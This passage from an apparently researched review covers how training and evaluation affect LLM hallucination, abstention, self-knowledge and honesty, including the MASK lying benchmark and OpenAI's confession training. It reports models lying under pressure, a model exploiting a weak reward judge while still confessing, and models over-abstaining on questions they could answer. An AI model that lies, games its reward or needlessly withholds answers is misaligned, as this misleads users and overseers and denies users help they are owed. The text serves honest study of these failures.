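For the last row, the equation gives 0.5 − 0.0625 − 0.2125 = 0.225. The model in that row can answer more questions correctly than the model in the row above, but it is no better at selecting which answers to withhold. A developer who looked only at the risk might wrongly credit it with more self-knowledge.

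If a model withholds answers at random, on average 40% of the withheld answers will be wrong, the same as its base error rate, however many it withholds. A model that uses any self-knowledge should exceed 40%, but at low coverage it can't do so by much. If it withheld 80 of its 100 answers, at most 40 of the 80 could be wrong, so even perfect choices would give a D of only 50%.

### What training to abstain added

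Zhang and colleagues applied the equation to TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' training method, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately on NaturalQuestions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which gave nine combinations of model and dataset. For comparison, they took the untrained models' answers and withheld as many as the trained models did, using a confidence score to choose which. The table shows averages over the nine combinations. The random row follows from the published risks and coverages.

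| | Wrong, of answers withheld | Net errors corrected, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, withheld at random | about 55% | 0 |
| Untrained, log-probability of the answer | 59.47% | 0 |
| Untrained, P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Untrained, semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

The trained models were far better than chance at choosing which questions to answer, so the reward did not simply make them answer less. But they chose no better than the untrained models did with semantic entropy, a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers. TruthRL still had a lower average risk, at 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers were better.

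Log-probability was a poor baseline for TruthRL. It was hardly better than withholding answers at random, and slightly worse for both Qwen models on PopQA. Comparing TruthRL only with log-probability would therefore have made the training appear to improve self-knowledge greatly. The models reasoned before answering, so the wording of an answer may have been nearly settled by the time they wrote it, whether or not it was right.

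Semantic entropy needed ten additional replies to each question, while the trained models decided whether to answer within a single reply. Training therefore gave them a practical ability, even if it created no new information. The nearly equal results don't prove that both methods used the same signal. They also don't show how much the models' own choices improved, because the untrained models answered under a prompt that didn't offer "I don't know".

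### Training for accuracy, then selecting answers

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could get it without rewarding abstention. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the same models only to answer correctly, then had a separate program withhold the least confident answers. When the program used a probe, the average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage, and the risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lower average came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher, close to a tie.

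The difference from R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say whether it is sure, was much larger. R-Tuning had a risk of 29.0%, while accuracy training followed by the probe had a risk of 20.9% at the same coverage. Even the untrained models had a lower risk than R-Tuning, 23.6%, when semantic entropy was used to decide which answers to withhold.

A separate program also lets the developer choose the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

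Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination but often weakened the model's own confidence signals. The losses were largest for Llama, where the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. Easier questions can't explain the fall because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, as Fleming and Lau warned. Rewarding correct answers may also have made Llama repeat its wrong answers more consistently, which would lower semantic entropy even when the model was unsure.

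A probe refitted to the trained model performed much better, so most of the information remained in the activations. Better answers also usually outweighed the weaker signals. Averaged over all coverage levels, risk fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure.

Abstention training also left some information unused. After Qwen3-8B was trained with TruthRL, a probe could still pick out doubtful answers among those the model chose to give. Withholding these answers too sometimes gave a lower risk than accuracy training followed by a probe, but only at low coverage.

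Comparisons at equal coverage depend on what counts as an abstention. When Moon stated a scoring rule without the added "I abstain" line, small models declined more correct answers on average than P(True) would have at the same coverage, but some models declined fewer. Abstentions appeared in the first sentence of about 13% of replies and only later in another 8%, so a program that checked only the first sentence would have missed more than a third of them.

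### Fewer errors without better choices

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They kept TruthRL's rewards for correct and wrong answers and varied the reward for "I don't know". The last column below shows what each model would have scored if it had withheld the same number of its original answers at random.

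| | Correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Correct / wrong if random |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, no option to abstain | 46.8 / 53.2 / – | – |
| Granite, option offered, no training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 44 / 50 |
| Granite, abstention reward −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 43 / 49 |
| Granite, abstention reward 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 10 / 11 |
| Granite, random "I don't know" labels, then reward 0 | 13.0 / 14.0 / 73.0 | 13 / 14 |
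| Qwen, no option to abstain | 67.5 / 32.5 / – | – |
| Qwen, option offered, no training | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 63 / 30 |
| Qwen, abstention reward 0.3 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 39 / 19 |

Before the run in the fifth row, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, its errors had fallen from 53% to 14% of all questions. Withholding answers at random would have produced the same large apparent reduction in hallucination.

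A model's abstention rate before training also matters. Jha and colleagues describe an abstention reward of −0.25 as a good balance for Granite, but training with it barely raised the model's abstention rate, from 6.6% of questions to 7.0%.

After training with an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen got about 10% of the questions wrong, better than the 19% expected if it had withheld answers at random. But before this training, Qwen had also chosen its few abstentions fairly well. Giving it the option to abstain removed about five wrong answers and two correct ones per 100 questions.

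Signal detection theory separately measures how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′) and how readily it answers (criterion). If Qwen's underlying answers stayed the same, training raised its d′ from about 0.9 to 1.0 and moved its criterion from about −1.4 to about 0. On this reading, Qwen became far more cautious but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

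The estimate is rough, because the test had only about 100 questions and training may have changed Qwen's answers. In another run, where Qwen never abstained, it got only 60.6% right after training. If its underlying accuracy was also that low here, its d′ after training would be nearly 1.5. The study therefore doesn't show whether Qwen's self-knowledge improved.

The opposite pattern appeared in mathematics. With an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite's errors on a set of competition problems fell from 50% to 34% with no abstentions, so the whole reduction came from more correct answers. The model almost never output "I don't know", which left the abstention reward almost nothing to reinforce.

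### Abstentions that mostly replaced errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for selective abstention. Its method, Binary RAR, finds web documents related to a reply and has another model check whether they contradict it. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. To keep the trained model from abstaining on everything, Chen and colleagues rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model.

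The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on requests people made to chatbots, then tested it on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table combines their published error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
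| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model gave 44.4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2.4 fewer correct ones. About 95% of the additional abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, compared with the 78% expected if the model had abstained at random. On GPQA, the figures were about 83% and 51%.

When the trained model had to answer every question, its accuracy barely changed, going from 20.2% before training to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. It had not learned many new answers or forgotten many old ones, so most of the fall in errors came from choosing which answers to withhold. It had not memorized which test questions were difficult, because the training used different prompts.

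The model was similarly selective in longer replies. In biographies, it cut mostly false claims. The average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

These results are hard to explain if rewarding abstention only reduces answering. But they don't show that training created the ability to choose when to abstain, because Chen and colleagues did not measure the untrained model's confidence. On GPQA, the untrained model abstained too rarely for us to learn much from its choices.

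### Connecting a signal the model already had

Training could also improve a model's choices about when to answer without improving its self-knowledge. If the activations already distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, the reward only has to link that difference to saying "I don't know". Chen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the reward strengthens a way of expressing uncertainty that the model learned in earlier training. The near-tie between TruthRL and semantic entropy also fits this explanation.

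In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to build its fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning the model, they trained a probe on its activations at the end of each question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then applied the probe to new questions and kept the quarter with the clearest predictions. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to answer the kept questions that the probe classed as known and to say "I don't know" to the others.

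Their score combines how well a model keeps answering questions it knew with how well it declines those it didn't, and 100 is perfect. After training only on trivia, Llama 3 8B scored higher on all three tests than a version trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels: 77.1 against 74.4 on new trivia, 64.0 against 58.7 on NaturalQuestions and 68.3 against 63.5 on science exam questions. Qwen3-8B also improved on all three, but by only half a point on the science questions.

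This shows that a model can learn to abstain by using distinctions its activations already contained, and that this learning carries over to other questions. But much of the benefit may come from training on clear examples, whatever the source of the labels. When Qwen was trained only on questions it had answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times, its trivia score was 76.2, close to the 77.6 it reached with An and colleagues' method.

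The connection can help only where there is a signal to connect. For the questions closest to its boundary, the probe had an AUROC below 0.6, little better than chance.

Both sensitivity (d′) and the criterion can change from one generation of a commercial model to the next. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should decline. The criterion moved towards acting between two generations of DeepSeek and between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Sensitivity hardly changed between the DeepSeek models, from 1.27 to 1.32, but rose from 1.37 to 1.78 between the GPT models. These models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show what caused either change.

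### Does discrimination itself improve?

A rise in AUROC would be better evidence of improved self-knowledge than more abstention or better calibration. A developer can improve calibration just by rescaling the confidence scores. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rescaling doesn't change the risk at any level of coverage if the scores stay in the same order.

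In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training a small Qwen model to predict whether its own actions would succeed lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of the steps succeeded, so most of the improvement in calibration came from learning that failure was common. The model also got better at distinguishing successes from failures on the first steps of a task, but its AUROC rose by only about 0.05 to 0.08 relative to a control.

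Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found larger gains. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then fine-tuned the model to state, as its confidence, the usual accuracy of answers with that level of consistency. The first three test sets below contain new questions from the training subjects, and the last three contain questions from new subjects.

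| AUROC of stated confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Accuracy barely changed, so easier questions can't explain the rise. This is good evidence that a model's stated confidence can become more informative, even on subjects outside its training. But the model learned to report how consistent its answers were, a property they already had before training. When Steyvers and colleagues left out the conversion to accuracy, so that training gave the model no information about which answers were right, the AUROC was just as high.

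The skill was also narrow. Training the model to rate its confidence in one answer did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to choose did not help it rate its confidence. A general improvement in self-knowledge should have helped with both. Training on the two tasks together gave better results on the new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.79 in medicine.

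In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such training teaches by training ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of this gain may have arisen because the measurement method changed. The untrained models stated their confidence in words, while a probe read it from the trained ones.

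The models' predictions tracked their true accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on more distant subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. For example, when a Qwen model trained on medical questions was tested on other medical topics, its predictions correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It assigned high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

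Yax and colleagues compare the first kind of prediction to that of an outside observer who has learned which topics a model finds hard, and the second to a model reading its own state. Only the second carried over to very different subjects. Training of this kind may therefore help with errors that vary between attempts, but it leaves most self-consistent errors undetected when the training included no similar errors.

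The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked small models trivia questions and, in separate prompts, whether they knew the answers. At each step of training, they made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, then moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was correct.

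This raised d′ in all five models tested. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 although accuracy fell by a point, so the model had not simply learned more answers. In Gemma 3 4B, d′ rose from 0.04 to 0.92, and accuracy also rose. The AUROC of the models' confidence in saying "yes" also rose in the Qwen models, so their improvement was not merely a change in how often they said it.

Park and colleagues report improvements on other question sets and in other languages. They also taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-assessment only on ordinary trivia. The model also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts, which it could not have done just by learning which trivia topics were hard.

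These results show that training can greatly improve what a model reports about its own knowledge, but it is less clear that the underlying signal improved. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.76. Orgad and colleagues' probes, which read activations at the end of the question in models without such training, reached 0.76 and 0.77 on trivia. Those models were larger, so the comparison is only suggestive, but training may have brought the models' reports up to the level of the information already in their activations.

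Studies of confidence rewards report different effects on AUROC. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) reports a substantial rise with stable accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved calibration but lowered AUROC unless a fine-tuning stage first taught the model to use a wider range of confidence values.

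A high AUROC can also come from worse answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that one logarithmic reward gave a small Qwen model an AUROC of 0.94, but its accuracy fell from 45% to 20%. This would happen if the model had learned to give deliberately wrong answers with very low confidence. To show that training improved self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare the best available signal before and after training, on new subjects and at similar accuracy.

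## What should honesty interventions change under each diagnosis?

Developers often describe a model that says "I don't know" as more honest than one that guesses, but the right intervention depends on why the model guesses. If hallucinations were lies, a developer could fix them by getting the model to say what it already believes. That wouldn't work for a model that gives a date for Adam Kalai's birthday when its training data didn't include one, because the model has no belief about the date.

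### Is a hallucination a lie?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. Someone who makes an honest error believes the false statement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a third case, in which the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true. Such a speaker doesn't need to keep track of the truth, as a liar must in order to contradict it. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this idea to chatbots, arguing that they produce text that looks like human writing without any concern for truth, and that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a failed attempt to perceive the world.

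Under the missing-signal explanation, a hallucination resembles an honest error. If Llama names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace in every sample, and nothing in its activations marks the answer as doubtful, it is much like a person who sincerely misremembers. The disconnected-signal explanation is closest to Frankfurt's indifference, because information about the answer's reliability exists but doesn't affect whether the model gives that answer. A model with a low threshold is only partly indifferent, because it picks the answer most likely to be right but states it as fact even when it is unlikely to be right.

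*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* uses a standard that covers all of these cases. An epistemically honest speaker makes claims only as strongly as the evidence justifies, so a model's honesty doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct. The paper cites DeVilling, who calls chatbots "polite liars" and blames training with human feedback for rewarding the appearance of sincerity over evidence. Despite the word "liars", DeVilling is accusing chatbots of indifference rather than lying.

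None of the three explanations requires the model to believe that its answer is false. A student who is 60% sure that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford thinks the answer is probably right. At 30%, the student thinks it is probably wrong but may have no answer that seems better. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie must contradict something the speaker believes, and a student giving a weak best guess has no stronger guess to contradict.

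Blind guesses are a harder case. Someone who picks a birthday at random should realise that it is almost certainly wrong, and would come close to lying by stating it as fact. The same applies to a model only if it judges whether the date is right while answering. A model can give a low probability to a true sentence because the wording is unusual, so the low probability it gives to the words "15 June" is not such a judgement. P(True) is closer to one, but researchers obtain it by asking a separate question afterwards.

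Lie detectors that read a model's activations may not catch hallucinations. A detector trained on statements that contradict a model's beliefs would learn to recognise that contradiction, but a model that invents a birthday may have no belief about the date to contradict. Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes trained on one task often fail on another is a further reason for doubt. Researchers could train a detector on lies and test whether it separates wrong answers on SimpleQA from correct answers to equally hard questions. A high AUROC would suggest that hallucinations have more in common with lies than the three explanations imply.

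### Why a more accurate model need not be more honest

The MASK benchmark measures lying separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about it neutrally three times to establish what the model believes, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model extracts the answer from each reply. The benchmark counts a lie when the statement under pressure differs from a consistent belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief differs from the truth.

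DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so MASK would classify it as having no belief, and no date it gave under pressure could count as a lie. If a model gave the same wrong date every time, MASK would treat that date as its belief, and repeating it under pressure would be honest but inaccurate. MASK's measure of lying therefore excludes most hallucinations by design.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Making a model larger could therefore reduce its factual errors without making it lie less. The researchers criticise developers for confusing accuracy with honesty, and cite a 2023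 Anthropic evaluation that defined honesty as providing accurate and factual information.

The lying rates were measured under pressure to make false statements, so they are weak evidence of how models behave without it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include private instructions to give the user a false account, requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and requests for disinformation. A model that complies may be following instructions too readily. A question about Kalai's birthday involves no such pressure, because the person asking wants the right date.

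Some of the contradictions that MASK counts could also be failures of recall. In the experiment by Simhi and colleagues, a new prompt led Llama to contradict its earlier answer about Greenland's national animal, but nothing suggests an intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by checking that models' beliefs are consistent and writing prompts that supply a motive to lie. They also found that models admitted to lying when asked afterwards, which is some evidence that the benchmark measures more than unstable memory.

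A hallucination could turn into a lie under the kind of pressure in the "doubling down" examples, where the model has already said something false and must either stand by it or correct it. A chatbot that invents a birthday may have no belief about the date. If a user challenges it and it insists that it looked the date up, although it would deny this when asked neutrally, the second statement is a lie. Training against lying could stop the chatbot from claiming that it looked the date up without stopping it from inventing the date.

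The benchmark's honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so a model that never gave a clear answer would get a perfect score. The researchers report evasions separately, so readers could spot such a model, but a developer who trained only for the honesty score could produce one.

### Matching the intervention to the cause

Each explanation predicts that some interventions will work and others will not, and a developer can use the result to check the diagnosis.

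| | Should help | Should do little | Evidence against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Penalising errors in training and evaluation | A better detector of doubt | New abstentions remove right and wrong answers at the same rate |
| Disconnected signal | An outside threshold, a trained report of confidence, or training that links the signal to the decision | Stating a penalty in the prompt | The best probe separates right from wrong no better than the model's own choices do |
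| Missing signal | New knowledge, retrieval or outside checking | Rewarding admissions of doubt | A probe separates these errors from correct answers on new subjects |

If the model's threshold for answering is too low, the developer should change how training and evaluation score answers. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and giving partial credit for appropriate uncertainty. Such changes should remove many more errors than correct answers and barely change the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer, as Chen and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B.

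The same pattern would appear if training had connected a previously unused signal to the decision to answer. A developer can distinguish the two explanations by testing the model before training. If it already withholds its most doubtful answers when a prompt penalizes errors, the signal is connected and the model's threshold for answering is low. If the prompt has no effect but a probe can identify the model's errors, the signal is more likely to be disconnected, though the model may simply have misinterpreted the scoring rule.

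If the model's signal of doubt is disconnected from its answers, the developer can read the signal separately and leave the answers alone. An outside program can apply the threshold, as in Moon's experiments, or a small network can use the model's internal contributions to learn when to answer and when to abstain, as in the commit-abstain study. The developer can also train the model to write a report on its own answer, which users can read too.

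### Asking the model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such a report. After the model answers, it is prompted to list the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, judge whether the answer met each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. The score does not affect the reward for the main answer, and admitting a fault raises the confession's reward.

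Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers comparing a confession to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated on its task can collect a reward for reporting itself and still keep the reward for cheating. Separating the two rewards removes the conflict that abstention training has to manage. Under accuracy-only scoring, a model that admits doubt in its answer loses any chance of a point, but it can admit the same doubt in a confession without losing reward.

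In one published example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it tried to alternate the counts and failed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour in each test, because OpenAI defines it as a share of all cases, not only those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it failed to confess 44%.

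The tests included some that provoke hallucinations, but OpenAI's summary gives no separate figure for them. Confessions probably work less well on those tests. A model can recount the words in a sentence to check its length, and it can often find evidence in its own reply that it cheated on a task, but it can't tell whether Kalai was born on 15 June by rereading the date. To report the date as doubtful, the model needs some sign of its uncertainty that it can still access after answering.

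OpenAI's account of the failures supports this. Nearly all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake, rather than when it was trying to mislead. The missing-signal explanation describes models that don't realise their answers are wrong, and rewarding honesty gives them nothing more to report. Confidence training seemed to have the same limit in the study by Yax and colleagues.

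A confession should help more when the signal exists but the answer doesn't reflect it. In another experiment, the researchers used a deliberately weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit this judge, so its answers scored better with it but worse with a stronger one. The weak judge also scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate. By the end of training, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply. This suggests that a model could learn to guess to score well on a benchmark and still report that it had guessed, although the experiment concerned cheating, not missing facts.

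The reward model can score a confession without checking whether the main answer is correct. It rewards a confession that is complete and supported by evidence, and the researchers think that a truthful one is usually easier to write than a consistent false one. But on factual questions, a reward model without access to Kalai's birthday can't determine whether the model is right to be unsure of it, so a model might earn a good score by listing every date and name as uncertain. That list would include every hallucination but wouldn't help anyone tell which items were false.

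A developer should compare how often a model's confessions express doubt about wrong answers and about correct ones. If a model reported doubt about 80% of its errors and 75% of its correct answers, its confessions would contain almost no information, however candid they sounded. A much higher rate for errors would be evidence of a usable signal. A better test would compare the confessions with P(True) and a probe on the same answers, to find out how much of the available information the confessions include.

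Confessions also don't change the original answer. OpenAI has tested them on a small scale, presents them as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and acknowledges that they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If a model invents a birthday, the user still receives it unless the product shows the confession or withholds answers that the model reports as doubtful. Withholding those answers would make the confession a threshold applied outside the model, and like other such thresholds it would block some correct answers.

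### When there is nothing to report

If a model has no usable signal to distinguish some of its errors from correct answers, rewarding candour can only change how many such questions it answers. It should answer them all if the penalty for errors is light and decline them all if the penalty is heavy. Fixing these errors requires outside information, through facts added in training, documents retrieved when the user asks, or a separate check on the finished answer.

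For some questions, retrieval has to start even when the model is confident. In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs a model that lacks confidence in a response to use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. This works for doubtful answers, but it would not trigger a search if the model were consistently confident that Obama was born in Chicago. To catch errors of this kind, a developer needs a rule based on the type of question, so that the system looks up every birthday, drug dose or citation.

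One of the Spec's examples, about MD5 hashes, comes close to such a rule. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it and can give it directly. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, and the Spec recommends suggesting a dedicated tool. A model could recognise that hashes of uncommon words need a tool without being able to tell whether a particular hash is right.

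Outside information often fails to correct a model's errors, as the low correction rates in Kim and colleagues' tests showed. A retrieved page may even repeat the misconception that the model learned. If errors persist when the model has the right document, missing knowledge is not the only cause, and the developer should check whether the model uses the document.

Adding knowledge can also make self-knowledge harder. Kalai and colleagues compare a small model that knows no Māori with one that knows some. The first can avoid errors by declining every question in Māori, but the second has to work out which ones it can answer. A developer who teaches a model part of a new subject should therefore measure its errors again, because questions it used to decline may now seem familiar enough to answer.

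### What developers ask for and measure

The 2025 OpenAI guidelines treat lying and uncertainty under separate rules. The rule against lying forbids statements the model knows to be untrue, although developers and users can override it with explicit instructions. The rule on uncertainty ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
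5. a confident wrong answer

The model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The more uncertain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more clearly it should say so. It should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential to the reply.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a revision organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That wording covers both lying and bluffing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reversed the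 five-way ranking, but it may have changed parts of it.

A written policy doesn't show how models behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec, whose defaults cover honesty and factuality. Developers also publish factual scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The GPT-5 system card, which Kalai and colleagues cite, shows much the same contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA as their own tests do. By the Spec's ranking, the newer model did far better, with about 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer correct ones. But these figures don't distinguish hedged answers from confident ones, so they cover only part of the ranking, nor do they explain why the newer model abstained more. A lower hallucination rate could come from a higher threshold for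 answering, a better signal of what the model knows, or more knowledge, and only more knowledge would normally raise the share of correct answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* keeps hedged answers separate. Its 3,000 questions concern invented things, events after a model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. It sorts replies into abstentions, hedged answers, confident correct answers and confident wrong answers, then calculates

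restraint = share of replies that abstain or hedge

resistance = 1 − share of replies that are confident and wrong

If a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions, hedges on 20, and gives 5 confident correct answers and 25 confident wrong ones, its restraint is 0.70 and its resistance is 0.75. A third score measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on its unhedged answers.

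The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all of them could find information that a document contained, so the differences had little to do with reading ability. Models that showed more restraint were not reliably better calibrated, so an intervention that makes a model abstain more may leave its confidence just as misleading. With only 14 models, the relationship between restraint and calibration remains uncertain.

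This benchmark can't detect excessive caution, because it contains only questions that a model should struggle with. A model that declined all 3,000 would get perfect scores for restraint and resistance. A confident correct answer about an obscure fact lowers the restraint score. A developer would need to pair the benchmark with ordinary questions the model can answer, and report how many of those it declines.

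### Answering with doubt instead of declining

Whenever a model abstains on a question it would have got right, the user loses out. A student misses a correct explanation, or a patient has to look elsewhere for information the model had. Yona and colleagues showed in a simulation how large this loss can be. A model that can express degrees of confidence can give an answer and say how sure it is, instead of stating the answer as fact or withholding it.

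The Spec's ranking requires the model to choose among the three without knowing whether its answer is right. Numbers make the choice clearer, although OpenAI supplies none. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the average scores are

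confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedged answer: 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.5

The model should decline when p is below about 42%, hedge between 42% and 83%, and state the answer plainly above 83%. Without the option to hedge, it should decline everything below 67%. Hedging therefore lets it give answers between 42% and 67% that it would otherwise withhold, and adds a warning to those between 67% and 83%. Different scoring would move these thresholds. If a hedged error were penalized almost as heavily as a confident one, and a hedged right answer were worth little, hedging would never be the best choice.

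The earlier model with an AUROC of 0.79 gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it withholds its 40 least confident answers, it withholds about 14 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. If it hedges all 40 instead, the user receives those 14 correct answers, and the number of confident errors still falls from 40 to 14. But the hedged answers are right only 35% of the time on average, below the 42% at which hedging becomes worthwhile. The model should hedge the answers more likely to be right and decline the rest, which it can do only if its confidence also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within those 40.

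OpenAI's Model Spec recommends expressing uncertainty in everyday phrases. A model with no leading guess should say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", and one whose leading guess could well be wrong should say "I think" or "It might be". It should avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. For quantities, it can give a range. In the Spec's example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age could answer "100–150" but not "127".

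Everyday phrases such as "I think" are easier to read than percentages but less precise. "I think" could describe an answer that is 45% likely to be right or one that is 80% likely, and a user deciding whether to check a drug dose may need to know which. Percentages help only if they match the model's accuracy, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested often stated far too much confidence.

Hedging can fail in the same way as abstention. Because a hallucination is a confidently stated falsehood, a model could avoid hallucinating by adding "I think" to every sentence, but users would soon learn to ignore the phrase. The Spec classes "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash as a violation, though a less serious one than the same hash without the hedge. It also rejects a vague reply about why one company wants to buy another, in favor of one that reports what is known and offers possible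 reasons.

To test whether a model's hedges are informative, an evaluator can compare the accuracy of its hedged and unhedged answers at a given level of hedging. If both are right 60% of the time, only the model's style has changed. If unhedged answers are right 90% of the time and hedged ones 45%, users can act on the difference. Training on human preferences may undo this gain, since raters in Zhou and colleagues' study disliked expressions of uncertainty. A developer who rewards hedging in one stage of training could therefore remove it in the next.
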